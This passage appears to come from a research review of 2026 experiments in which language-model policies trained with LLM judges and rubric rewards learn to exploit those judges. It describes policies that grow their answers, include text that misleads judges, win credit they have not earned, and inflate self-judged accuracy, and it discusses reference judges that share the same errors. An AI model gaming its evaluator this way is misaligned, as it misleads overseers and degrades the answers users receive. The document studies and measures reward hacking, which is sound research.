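A larger comparison found no such contrast. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained policies with 12 verifiers. On PRBench, a test of professional questions in law and finance, average answer length rose from roughly 1,900 tokens (law) and 2,400 tokens (finance) to about 4,900, and it rose under every verifier used. A cause shared by all the runs would best explain this, and it could be the algorithm, a bias common to the verifiers, or rubrics that reward covering more points. The limit on answer length may also have hidden differences between verifiers, because the share of answers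 cut off varied. The paper does not claim to separate useful detail from exploitation of the verifier. In another of its runs, answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one token within 40 steps.

### Five judges with the same rubrics

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiment in swapping prompted judges, reported in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, which shares only its main title with Soumik's audit. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 100 steps on medical and scientific questions. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. They varied the judge and kept the policy, questions, rubrics and training settings the same.

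The table shows the medical policies' results on HealthBench. The lengths and the first score come from 1,000 questions with answers cut off at 1,024 tokens. The second score comes from all 3,931 English questions with a limit of 8,192 tokens. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both cases.

| Training judge | Mean characters | Answers of 4,000 characters or more | Score with short limit | Score with long limit |
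|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,610 | 4.2% | 0.266 | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% | 0.310 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% | 0.296 | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% | 0.317 | 0.338 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97.0% | 0.208 | 0.322 |

The fifth judge, Qwen3-235B, led to a score of 0.309 with the long limit, but the paper gives no length for its policy.

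All four policies in the table learned to write much longer answers, and the size of the increase depended heavily on the judge. Answers were 57% longer with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge than with Gemini. The true gap is probably wider, because the length limit cut off nearly all of the GPT-OSS policy's answers. These cutoffs would also explain why this policy scored below the starting model with the short limit and well above it with the long one.

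The exact lengths are less certain. The paper's text gives an average of 2,930 characters for the GPT-4o-mini policy, not 3,869, which would make its answers slightly shorter than the Gemini policy's. However, a graph of the training runs supports the finding that training with Gemini as the judge produced the shortest answers.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues did not measure how much each judge likes length, so the swap can't show that the judge with the strongest preference led to the longest answers. In an audit of related models, Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured longer answers more than GPT-4o did, yet here training with the Gemini-family judge led to shorter answers than training with the GPT-4o-family judge. These results don't contradict each other, because Soumik tested different models from the two families and used pairwise choices, not single ratings.

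The judges also applied the rubrics differently. For example, one physiology question's rubric required the answer "motilin" and the process it controls. The policy's answer left out the process, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.00 out of 5, while a newer DeepSeek model rated it 2.63. GRPO cancels out leniency that raises every answer's score equally, but a judge that deducts more for omissions gives complete answers a larger advantage. This could explain the DeepSeek policy's extra length, which would then be a response to the rubric and not to a bias.

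The researchers had an independent judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, regrade the saved answers to check their quality. Compared with GPT-4o-mini's grading, the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini lost 3.1 points out of 100, and one trained on GPT-4o lost 5.1. Policies trained on DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen lost between 0.7 and 2.0. This suggests that policies trained on GPT judges had picked up something that GPT-4o-mini overrates. It is probably not length, since the DeepSeek policy wrote more than the GPT-4o-mini policy and lost the least.

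HealthBench also has a category of questions that call for a simple answer. Four of the five policies scored 0.014 to 0.040 lower than the starting model on these questions, although all five improved overall. Unnecessary length could explain the drop, but the category has only 146 questions, and the policy with the longest answers improved slightly on it.

Changing the training method affected length at least as much as changing the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty reduced the average length from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score with the short limit from 0.296 to 0.314. Training with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, reduced the length to 1,629 characters at almost the same score. The drop from 3,869 to 1,629 is larger than the gap between any two judges in the table. But the short limit favours brief answers,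 so these scores don't prove that the removed text was useless.

### Pooling two judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues also tested whether two judges give a better reward than one. Averaging the ratings from Gemini and DeepSeek produced a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the scores for each judge alone. Their method, RaRE, adds two rules.

The first gives more weight to the more confident judge. For each judge, RaRE calculates an expected rating from the probabilities of the ratings 1 to 5, as Lee and colleagues' direct method did with 1 to 10, and weights it by

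confidence = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

Suppose one judge assigns probability 1 to a rating of 4, and the other assigns probability 0.5 each to 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4 and 3, and their confidences are 1 and 0.5. The pooled rating is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 ≈ 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a simple average.

The second rule removes answers on which the judges strongly disagree. For the medical questions, the threshold was a difference of 1.2 points. RaRE replaces the reward for such an answer with the mean reward of the remaining answers in its group, so the answer has zero advantage and no effect on the policy.

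With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, RaRE scored 0.364. The best single-judge policy scored 0.339, and RaRE without its second rule scored 0.330. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek was used only to detect disagreement, the score was 0.342. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, RaRE answered 41.2% correctly and the best single-judge policy 40.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant across five training runs.

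The HealthBench confidence intervals reflect only uncertainty from the choice of questions, not differences between training runs, which may be large. In one test of the disagreement rule with Gemini and DeepSeek, discarding no answers gave a score of 0.314, discarding 2% gave 0.273, and discarding 5% gave 0.330. There is no obvious reason why discarding 2% should hurt so much when discarding 5% helps. If chance can move a score by four points, it could also account for much of the 4.3-point spread between the single judges.

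Pooling judges doesn't reliably remove length bias either. Averaging halves a 0.2 bonus for long answers if only one judge gives it, but leaves it unchanged if both do. The disagreement rule may even discard padded answers that only one judge marked down. The paper reports that the shortest outputs came from pairing Gemini and DeepSeek under the disagreement rule, but it doesn't list average lengths for the pooled policies.

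### Whether the algorithm or the data could explain the growth

*Cliff* (2026) derives when GRPO itself pushes a policy toward longer answers. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, so the total pressure on length in a group is

length pressure = sum of (advantage × number of tokens)

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the length pressure (the sum of each answer's advantage times its length) is positive only if the better-scoring answers are longer. With two correct answers of 300 tokens (advantage +1) and two wrong ones of 200 tokens (advantage −1), the pressure is 600 − 400 = +200. If the lengths were swapped, it would be −200.

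The paper concludes that a policy cannot exploit GRPO through length, because writing more raises the reward only if longer answers are more often correct. That is true when the reward is an accurate check of correctness. When the reward comes from a judge, GRPO computes the advantage from the judge's score, so it amplifies any link between that score and length, including one due to bias.

The derivation gives every token equal weight, so it does not cover the GRPO formula that divides each answer's contribution by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that this formula favours long wrong answers. *λ-GRPO* argues that later versions of the algorithm reduce the length bias but do not adapt well across tasks.

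The algorithm alone seems to have had little effect on length in at least one short run. *R²PO* (2026) measured a standard GRPO model on 100 school mathematics problems after 100 training steps. Correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens, and wrong ones grew about 5%, from 281 to 295. The rubric-trained policies of Liu, Harrington and colleagues also had 100 steps, but their answers roughly doubled or tripled in length. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because medical advice leaves more room to expand than arithmetic does.

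GRPO can also shorten answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained with plain GRPO learned to give answers of almost no length. With rubric-based rewards and no length penalty, its answers grew until training became unstable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained with DPO for long enough also learn to give longer answers as a shortcut.

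Long examples in the starting data are a weaker explanation for the growth in length in most of these runs. Yuan and colleagues built their DPO pairs from the model's own answers, so no outside source of long text raised the average during those rounds. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained an untuned model that initially wrote 1,610 characters on average. The developer's own tuned version, Qwen3-4B, wrote 1,340, so the growth to 3,000 characters or more was not a shift toward the style of a normal chat model.

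A model's starting length can limit how much longer its responses become, though. Singhal and colleagues point out that their Stack policy already wrote close to the maximum length before training, so it had little room to gain reward by writing more. A small increase in length may reflect such a limit rather than an unbiased judge.

### Lists, markup and tone

Soumik's audit found that several judges prefer markdown over plain prose more strongly than they prefer longer answers over shorter ones, so policies trained on their feedback should use more headings and lists. The self-rewarding experiments and the study of five judges report answer length but not the amount of markup, so some of the added length may be lists. Liu, Harrington and colleagues saved their policies' answers, so someone could count the headings and list items without new training.

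The evidence on tone is mostly anecdotal. Lee and colleagues compared summaries by eye and noticed that the policy trained on AI feedback sometimes wrote run-on sentences. Several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?", although the original posts had not asked that. Neither pattern matches a bias found in the audits. Blind ratings of 70 summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence showed no significant difference between this policy and the one trained on human feedback.

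### The missing judge swap

None of these experiments changes only the judge, replacing one that an audit found to favour length with one that an audit found does not. Singhal and colleagues did this with fitted reward models. Liu, Harrington and colleagues swapped prompted judges but did not audit their preference for length.

Before choosing the two judges for a proper test, researchers would have candidate judges rate short and padded versions of the same answers, one at a time, using the rubric prompt from training. They would then train the policies with no length penalty, a high limit on answer length, and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by length.

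A third set of runs could shuffle the judge's scores among the answers in each group. The scores would then have no consistent link to length or quality, so any steady growth in answer length would have to come from the algorithm. If answers grew equally under both judges but not in the shuffled runs, the cause would be something the judges share, such as the rubric or a common bias. If answers grew more under the length-favouring judge, human raters could compare them with the other policies' answers to see whether the extra text was worth reading.

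## Training runs: judge errors that no audit had listed

Audits measure the biases their designers thought to test. Training reinforces anything that raises the score, so it can reward errors that nobody has looked for. Several experiments from 2026 found that policies gained from such errors, mostly by comparing the training judge with a stronger one. Their conclusions depend on how reliable the stronger judge is on the trained policies' outputs.

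### A weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and one with GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, they compared both verifiers' judgments of the untrained policy's answers with the majority vote of their three-model panel.

| Verifier | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly rejected, medicine | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly rejected, science |
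|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The figures are shares of all criteria. They show that GPT-4o-mini makes more mistakes and that it is too generous more often than too strict, but they don't show which features of an answer lead it to give undeserved credit.

Every 25 training steps, the verifier and the panel graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions per subject. From these grades, the researchers calculated the exploitation rate, their measure of wrong credit among newly credited criteria:

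exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If an answer newly earns credit for criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 3 / 10 = 30%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In repeats of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate rose by about as much.

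The rate of wrong credits can rise even when their number does not. Suppose 100 equally weighted criteria gain credit between two checkpoints, 39 of them wrongly, for a rate of 39%. If the policy later runs out of easy improvements and gains only 21 correct credits along with another 39 wrong ones, the rate rises to 39 / 60 = 65%. Ordinary variation between answers could produce those 39 wrong credits even if the policy had learned no new way to mislead the verifier.

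The reference reward is better evidence. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's own score kept rising. HealthBench scores from another grader, GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper's text gives a quarter). With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

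Even the policy with the weak verifier therefore ended well above its starting point. Its score fell only after the early gains had slowed. Each setting had a single run, so the final 0.04 difference between the two medical policies may partly reflect chance.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

For each of the 53,447 wrong credits in the four runs, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence about why the verifier had failed. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these into three types. The examples below are invented and come from a rubric for advice about a painkiller.

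| Error | Share | Example of a wrong credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the maximum dose and the time between doses, and the answer gives only the dose |
| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning about liver damage, and the answer only advises against exceeding the dose |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks about a particular blood thinner, and the answer mentions "other medicines" |

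GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both verifiers, in both subjects and throughout training. The researchers conclude that these errors reflect the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than one model's blind spots. The mix may also look more uniform than it was because GPT-5.4 described every failure and a smaller version of it sorted them by type.

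Tests for position, length or self-preference bias would not reveal any of these errors, but an audit could test for them now that they are known. For example, researchers could take a good answer, delete half of what a compound criterion requires, and count how often the verifier still gives credit. A verifier that often does so would probably push a policy toward answers that touch on every topic in the rubric but only partly meet its criteria.

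### Judges that do not see the rubric

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. When the three panel models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

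| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' design may explain this. About 90% of their weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% goes to criteria that reward it for being correct or avoiding faults. During training, the share of criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second.

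As a policy's answers met more of the "contains something" criteria, they contained more claims and more errors, but the proportion of wrong claims hardly changed. The correctness rating is based on the number of errors, so an answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate gets a lower rating. The drop in correctness ratings therefore doesn't show that each claim became more likely to be wrong.

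The judges' prompt for the comparison without the rubric also included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer this training produced. On HealthBench questions, the trained policy's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the untrained model's, compared with 1.02 on the researchers' own questions.

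An audit of the verifier could not have found this problem, because the fault lies in the rubric. Still, replacing GPT-4o-mini with a better verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, cut the drop in the overall rating by more than half in both subjects.

### Similar agreement scores, different policies

A verifier's overall accuracy predicted which of Mahmoud and colleagues' policies would do better, but the two verifiers differed greatly in accuracy. Liu, Yu and colleagues compared judges whose accuracy was much closer. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning.

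The researchers then trained policies on each judge. All the judges in the table gave their own policies high scores by the end.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Gold-standard scores of its policies by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained only on scores | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |

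The judge with the lowest agreement produced the policies that the gold-standard judge rated highest. Among judges that did not reason, larger ones delayed the fall in gold-standard scores but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not prevent it either.

The high gold-standard scores came from text that misled the judge, not from good answers. The researchers read more than 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained on feedback from the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found that the policy consistently used such text. They changed the gold-standard judge's instructions to counter this, but it did not work.

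The same policy also misled GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of Arena-Hard. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). Both the questions and the judging format, in which GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers, differed from those in the policy's training. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark, so the outcome also depends on the starting model.

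A judge that learns another judge's reasoning may also learn its weaknesses, so text that misleads the first would also mislead the second. The judges trained only on scores may have had weaknesses that the gold-standard judge did not share and could therefore detect. The paper does not test this explanation, which also doesn't fully account for the result with GPT-4.1, since the training judges had not imitated that model.

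The gold-standard scores of policies trained on reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies learned the misleading strategy late. A run of a few hundred steps could have ended before the problem appeared.

### Convincing but wrong answers

Mathematics needs no stronger judge, because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems from GSM8K and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. To keep accuracy low, Zhou made the model answer in a fixed format without its usual reasoning.

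After two rounds, the judge accepted 93.8% of the answers, up from 71.6%. The share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Zhou measures the difference between the judge's verdicts and the truth as

gap = share accepted − share correct

This is the same as

gap = (share wrong × rate of accepting wrong answers) − (share correct × rate of rejecting correct answers)

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones, so the share of answers it accepted exceeded the share that were correct by 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.51. After training, this gap was about 0.74.

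Zhou shows that the gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers. This limit measures how much a policy could exploit the judge, but does not predict how much it will. In the main experiment, the gap came close to its limit of 0.79. When the policy could reason step by step, its starting accuracy was 83.6%, and the gap after training was 0.09 out of a possible 0.16. There was no inflation on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the policy mostly answered correctly.

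Zhou also repeated the training but rewarded exact matches to the correct answer. The judge's acceptance rate then rose no faster than accuracy, which improved by about 3 percentage points. Only the source of the reward had changed, so the inflation came from the judge and not from DPO.

A preference for length does not explain the result either, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. The later answers were neatly presented but contained arithmetic errors.

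The judge could find these errors. When Zhou told it to recompute the solution while looking at the proposed answer, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%. Zhou concludes that seeing an answer pulls the judge toward agreeing with it, an effect known as anchoring.

In a replication with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none. A study with one run could have reached either conclusion, which is a reason for caution about the single runs in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, especially the lack of a trend with the strong verifier.

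### Whether a fixed bias can make two curves diverge

When there is no answer key, researchers often look for exploitation by plotting two judges' scores during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and graded them every 20 steps with both that judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test questions came from different benchmarks than the training questions.

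In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter policy, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. In the science run, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%.

Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in a judge could not make one curve fall while the other rises, because it would shift that judge's whole curve up or down by the same amount. They add that the comparison alone cannot rule out a reference judge whose errors change as the policy changes.

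That exception covers most of the biases that matter in training. A judge's rule can stay the same while its effect grows, because the policy produces more of the feature the judge responds to. Suppose each judge gives a fixed bonus or penalty to answers with some feature, and training raises the share of answers with that feature from 0% to 100%.

| Training judge's bonus | Reference judge's bonus | True quality | Training judge's score | Reference judge's score |
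|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.20 | −0.10 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| +0.30 | +0.20 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.60 |

With the biases in the top row, the curves diverge although the answers improve. With those in the bottom row, both scores rise although the answers get worse. The difference between the two judges' scores is

difference = (training judge's bonus − reference judge's bonus) × share of answers with the feature

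True quality cancels out. A growing difference shows only that the judges disagree about something that the policy is doing more often.

The argument does hold for a bias that adds the same amount to every answer, but such a bias cancels out in GRPO, so it would not have affected training.

Other evidence in the paper supports exploitation more directly. Late in training, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which add little for a reader. Claude's bias alone could explain the science result only if it lowered the average score by more than 20 points. However, every late answer in that run reached the maximum length, so some of the fall may come from answers being cut off.

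The paper also reports that when GPT-4o-mini and Claude disagreed about a criterion, GPT-4o-mini was almost always the one that accepted it. This could mean that GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, is lenient, or that Claude, the reference judge, is too strict.

The method named in the title removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. If a policy has learned a shortcut for satisfying one criterion, the shortcut is rewarded only at steps that keep that criterion.

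| Criteria removed at each step | Claude's score, medicine | Claude's score, science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

These are averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The peak scores differed much less, so the method mainly slowed the later decline. It did not correct the judge. In medicine, when the researchers removed about half the criteria, the share that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected fell only from 40.4% to 37.2%. Removing about 60% lowered Claude's medical score slightly below the baseline, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little. The researchers ran each setting once.

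### What an audit of ordinary answers predicts

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If a judge accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones at random, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

signal strength = 1 − rate of accepting wrong answers − rate of rejecting correct answers

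If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers is 70% of what a perfect judge would give. Training is slower but still favours correct answers.

Another judge could have the same error rates in the audit but accept wrong answers only when they contain a particular feature, which one wrong answer in five has. A policy can learn to add that feature to every wrong answer, and the judge will then accept all of them.

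Whether the policy learns to do this depends on how much the feature raises the reward and how often the policy already produces it. An audit can easily miss a rare feature. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples, and a feature that occurs in one answer in 1,000 has about an even chance of being absent from a sample of that size. But their policies wrote more than a million answers in a full training run of 1,200 steps.

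A judge's accuracy can also change because the answers it grades change. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong models. The study compared different models rather than following one model through training, and the review found no direct measurement of the same effect in reinforcement learning.

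Large differences in judges' accuracy are still a rough guide to how training will turn out. In another study they review, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. These thresholds do not hold in every setting. GPT-4o-mini was less than 81% accurate on Mahmoud and colleagues' science criteria, yet the reference reward of the policy trained with it as the judge rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

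An undiscovered error can push a policy in the opposite direction from a known bias. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, which Gupta and Joshi also review, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers. Anyone relying on an audit that found a preference for long answers would have expected the policy's answers to get longer. Such an audit could have been accurate for ordinary text and still have missed the error that determined the outcome.

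### When the reference judge shares the error

A stronger judge reveals exploitation only if it rejects the answers that misled the training judge. Zhou tested how well judges that were not used in the training did this by having them grade the Qwen3-4B policy's wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
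| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

If Gemma had been the reference judge, its overall acceptance rate would have risen from about 81% to 93%. Someone without the answer key would have seen an improvement under both judges and concluded that the training had worked, although accuracy had not improved.

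Requiring several judges to agree helps less than the number of judges suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. Zhou also used the three-family panel as the training reward. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a judge outside the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

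Shared errors affect Mahmoud and colleagues' measurements in the same way. The exploitation rate counts a wrong credit only when the whole panel agrees that it is wrong, so an answer that misleads one member is not counted. The panel's grades roughly matched those of experts, but the experts had graded answers from GPT-4 models. That match provides little evidence about how well the panel grades answers from a policy that has spent hundreds of steps learning what judges accept. Human grades of the trained policies' answers would be more informative, although training can also produce text that misleads people.

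A judge depends less on what it is shown if it has to commit to its own answer first. Zhou went further and had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then rewarded the policy if the two answers matched. In three training runs with Qwen3-4B, this reward never accepted a wrong answer. The method needs a final answer that a program can compare and a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, committing first made a small judge less reliable, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

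For open-ended questions, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that uses no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric:

self-internalization gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average with it

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the reference reward (0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the gap stopped improving midway through training, while the verifier's score kept rising.

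This makes the gap an easy-to-compute signal for when to stop, but it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, not whether the rubric describes a good answer. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept moving toward zero until the end, yet the panel rated the final policy's answers below the untrained model's when it did not see the rubric.

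## Experiments that give a judge a bias on purpose

Researchers know the size of a bias they insert, so they can see more clearly how a policy trained on the judge's feedback responds to it. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for a visible feature of the answer. Two other groups gave the judge a preference unrelated to the text it scored.

### A bonus for one feature

In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues' test environment, the ordinary judge and the one that looks for the chosen feature are both copies of Qwen3.5-27B. The ordinary judge's rubric score, from 0 to 1, is the clean score, and the training reward is

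reward = clean score + 0.5 if the feature is present

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. On each, they tested four features: particular words or phrases (lexical), a fixed structure (format), friendly closing phrases (tone) and praise of the answer itself (self-praise). The bonus for a feature is large enough that an answer that would score 0.4 without it gets 0.9 for praising itself, as much as a nearly perfect answer that doesn't.

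The average gap between the reward and the clean score is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earn it. Wang and colleagues count exploitation as starting at the first step where both this gap and the feature's frequency among the highest-scoring answers reach set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

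Six of the eight policies exploited the bonus.

| Dataset | Feature | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
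| VerInstruct | Tone | None | – | – |
| HealthBench | Format | None | – | – |

All eight runs used a bonus of the same size, but exploitation had appeared in only two of them by step 100 and in three by step 300. Liu, Harrington and colleagues' comparison of five judges ran for 100 steps. Steps in different experiments are not equivalent, but a short run without drift is weak evidence that a bias is harmless.

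### What makes a policy find a bias early

Wang and colleagues use "discoverability" for how soon a policy finds a bias. They link it to the odds ratio in the table, which they measured over the first 60 steps:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

An answer counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If 10% of unsuccessful answers contain self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6% of successful ones do. The researchers suggest that training reinforces a feature sooner when it tends to occur in good answers, because the policy is already learning to write more of them.

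Within each dataset, runs with higher odds ratios always had earlier onsets. With three runs in each of the two datasets, this would happen by chance one time in 36. But self-praise has the lowest ratio and the latest onset in both datasets, so anything else unusual about self-praise could explain most of the pattern.

The researchers also repeated two of the runs with different bonuses.

| Bonus | VerInstruct format: odds ratio | VerInstruct format: onset | HealthBench lexical: odds ratio | HealthBench lexical: onset |
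|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 0.79 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 0.87 | 70 |

In these two settings, the link between the odds ratio and the onset holds only for a bonus of 0.5, although Wang and colleagues say it holds for every bonus. With the other bonuses, the lexical feature had the lower odds ratio but the earlier onset. The comparison may be unfair because the settings come from different datasets, but the odds ratio for the lexical feature alone varied from 0.79 to 0.91, a wider gap than some of the differences between runs in the first table.

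The researchers also suggest that the other two policies never exploited the bonus because the features were too rare in those datasets. They did not extend the runs to check. Rarity would matter in GRPO because the bonus has no effect when no answer in a group receives it. If one answer in 1,000 has the feature, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain it.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gives stronger evidence that frequency matters. It predicts which of a judge's loopholes a GRPO policy will exploit first, using both how often the policy produces a pattern and how often the judge accepts it. This combined measure, called exposure, ranked the pattern that was exploited first at the top in all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred. Ranking patterns only by how often the judge accepted wrong answers containing them put that pattern at the top in six of the 12.

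Suppose a judge accepts one misleading pattern 90% of the time and another 30% of the time. If the policy writes the first in 0.1% of answers and the second in 4%, the judge wrongly rewards the first in 0.09% of answers and the second in 1.2%. The policy will probably learn the second pattern sooner, although an audit would rank the first as the worse fault.

The researchers tested the measure by masking patterns. Masking the pattern the judge accepted most often did not change which one the policy exploited first, but masking the pattern with the highest exposure delayed exploitation and moved it to another pattern. They also added two patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data, each in 3% to 3.8% of examples, and exposure predicted which pattern was exploited first in all six runs. A pattern that the judge accepts more often can still replace it later if the policy keeps producing that pattern.

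Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, where few answers earn a reward. GRPO gives a rewarded answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are rewarded. If one answer in a group of eight scores 1 and the rest score 0, its advantage is about 2.6, but if four answers score 1, each has an advantage of 1.

Predicting whether a policy will pick up a judge's bias therefore requires knowing how often the starting policy produces the feature, as well as auditing the judge. The answers in almost any group differ in length, so training can reward longer ones from the start. This may be why the policies trained by Liu, Harrington and colleagues wrote much longer answers after only 100 steps. A rare habit of the judge's own writing could take far longer to appear in a policy that had not learned from related text.

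### How fast a bias spreads

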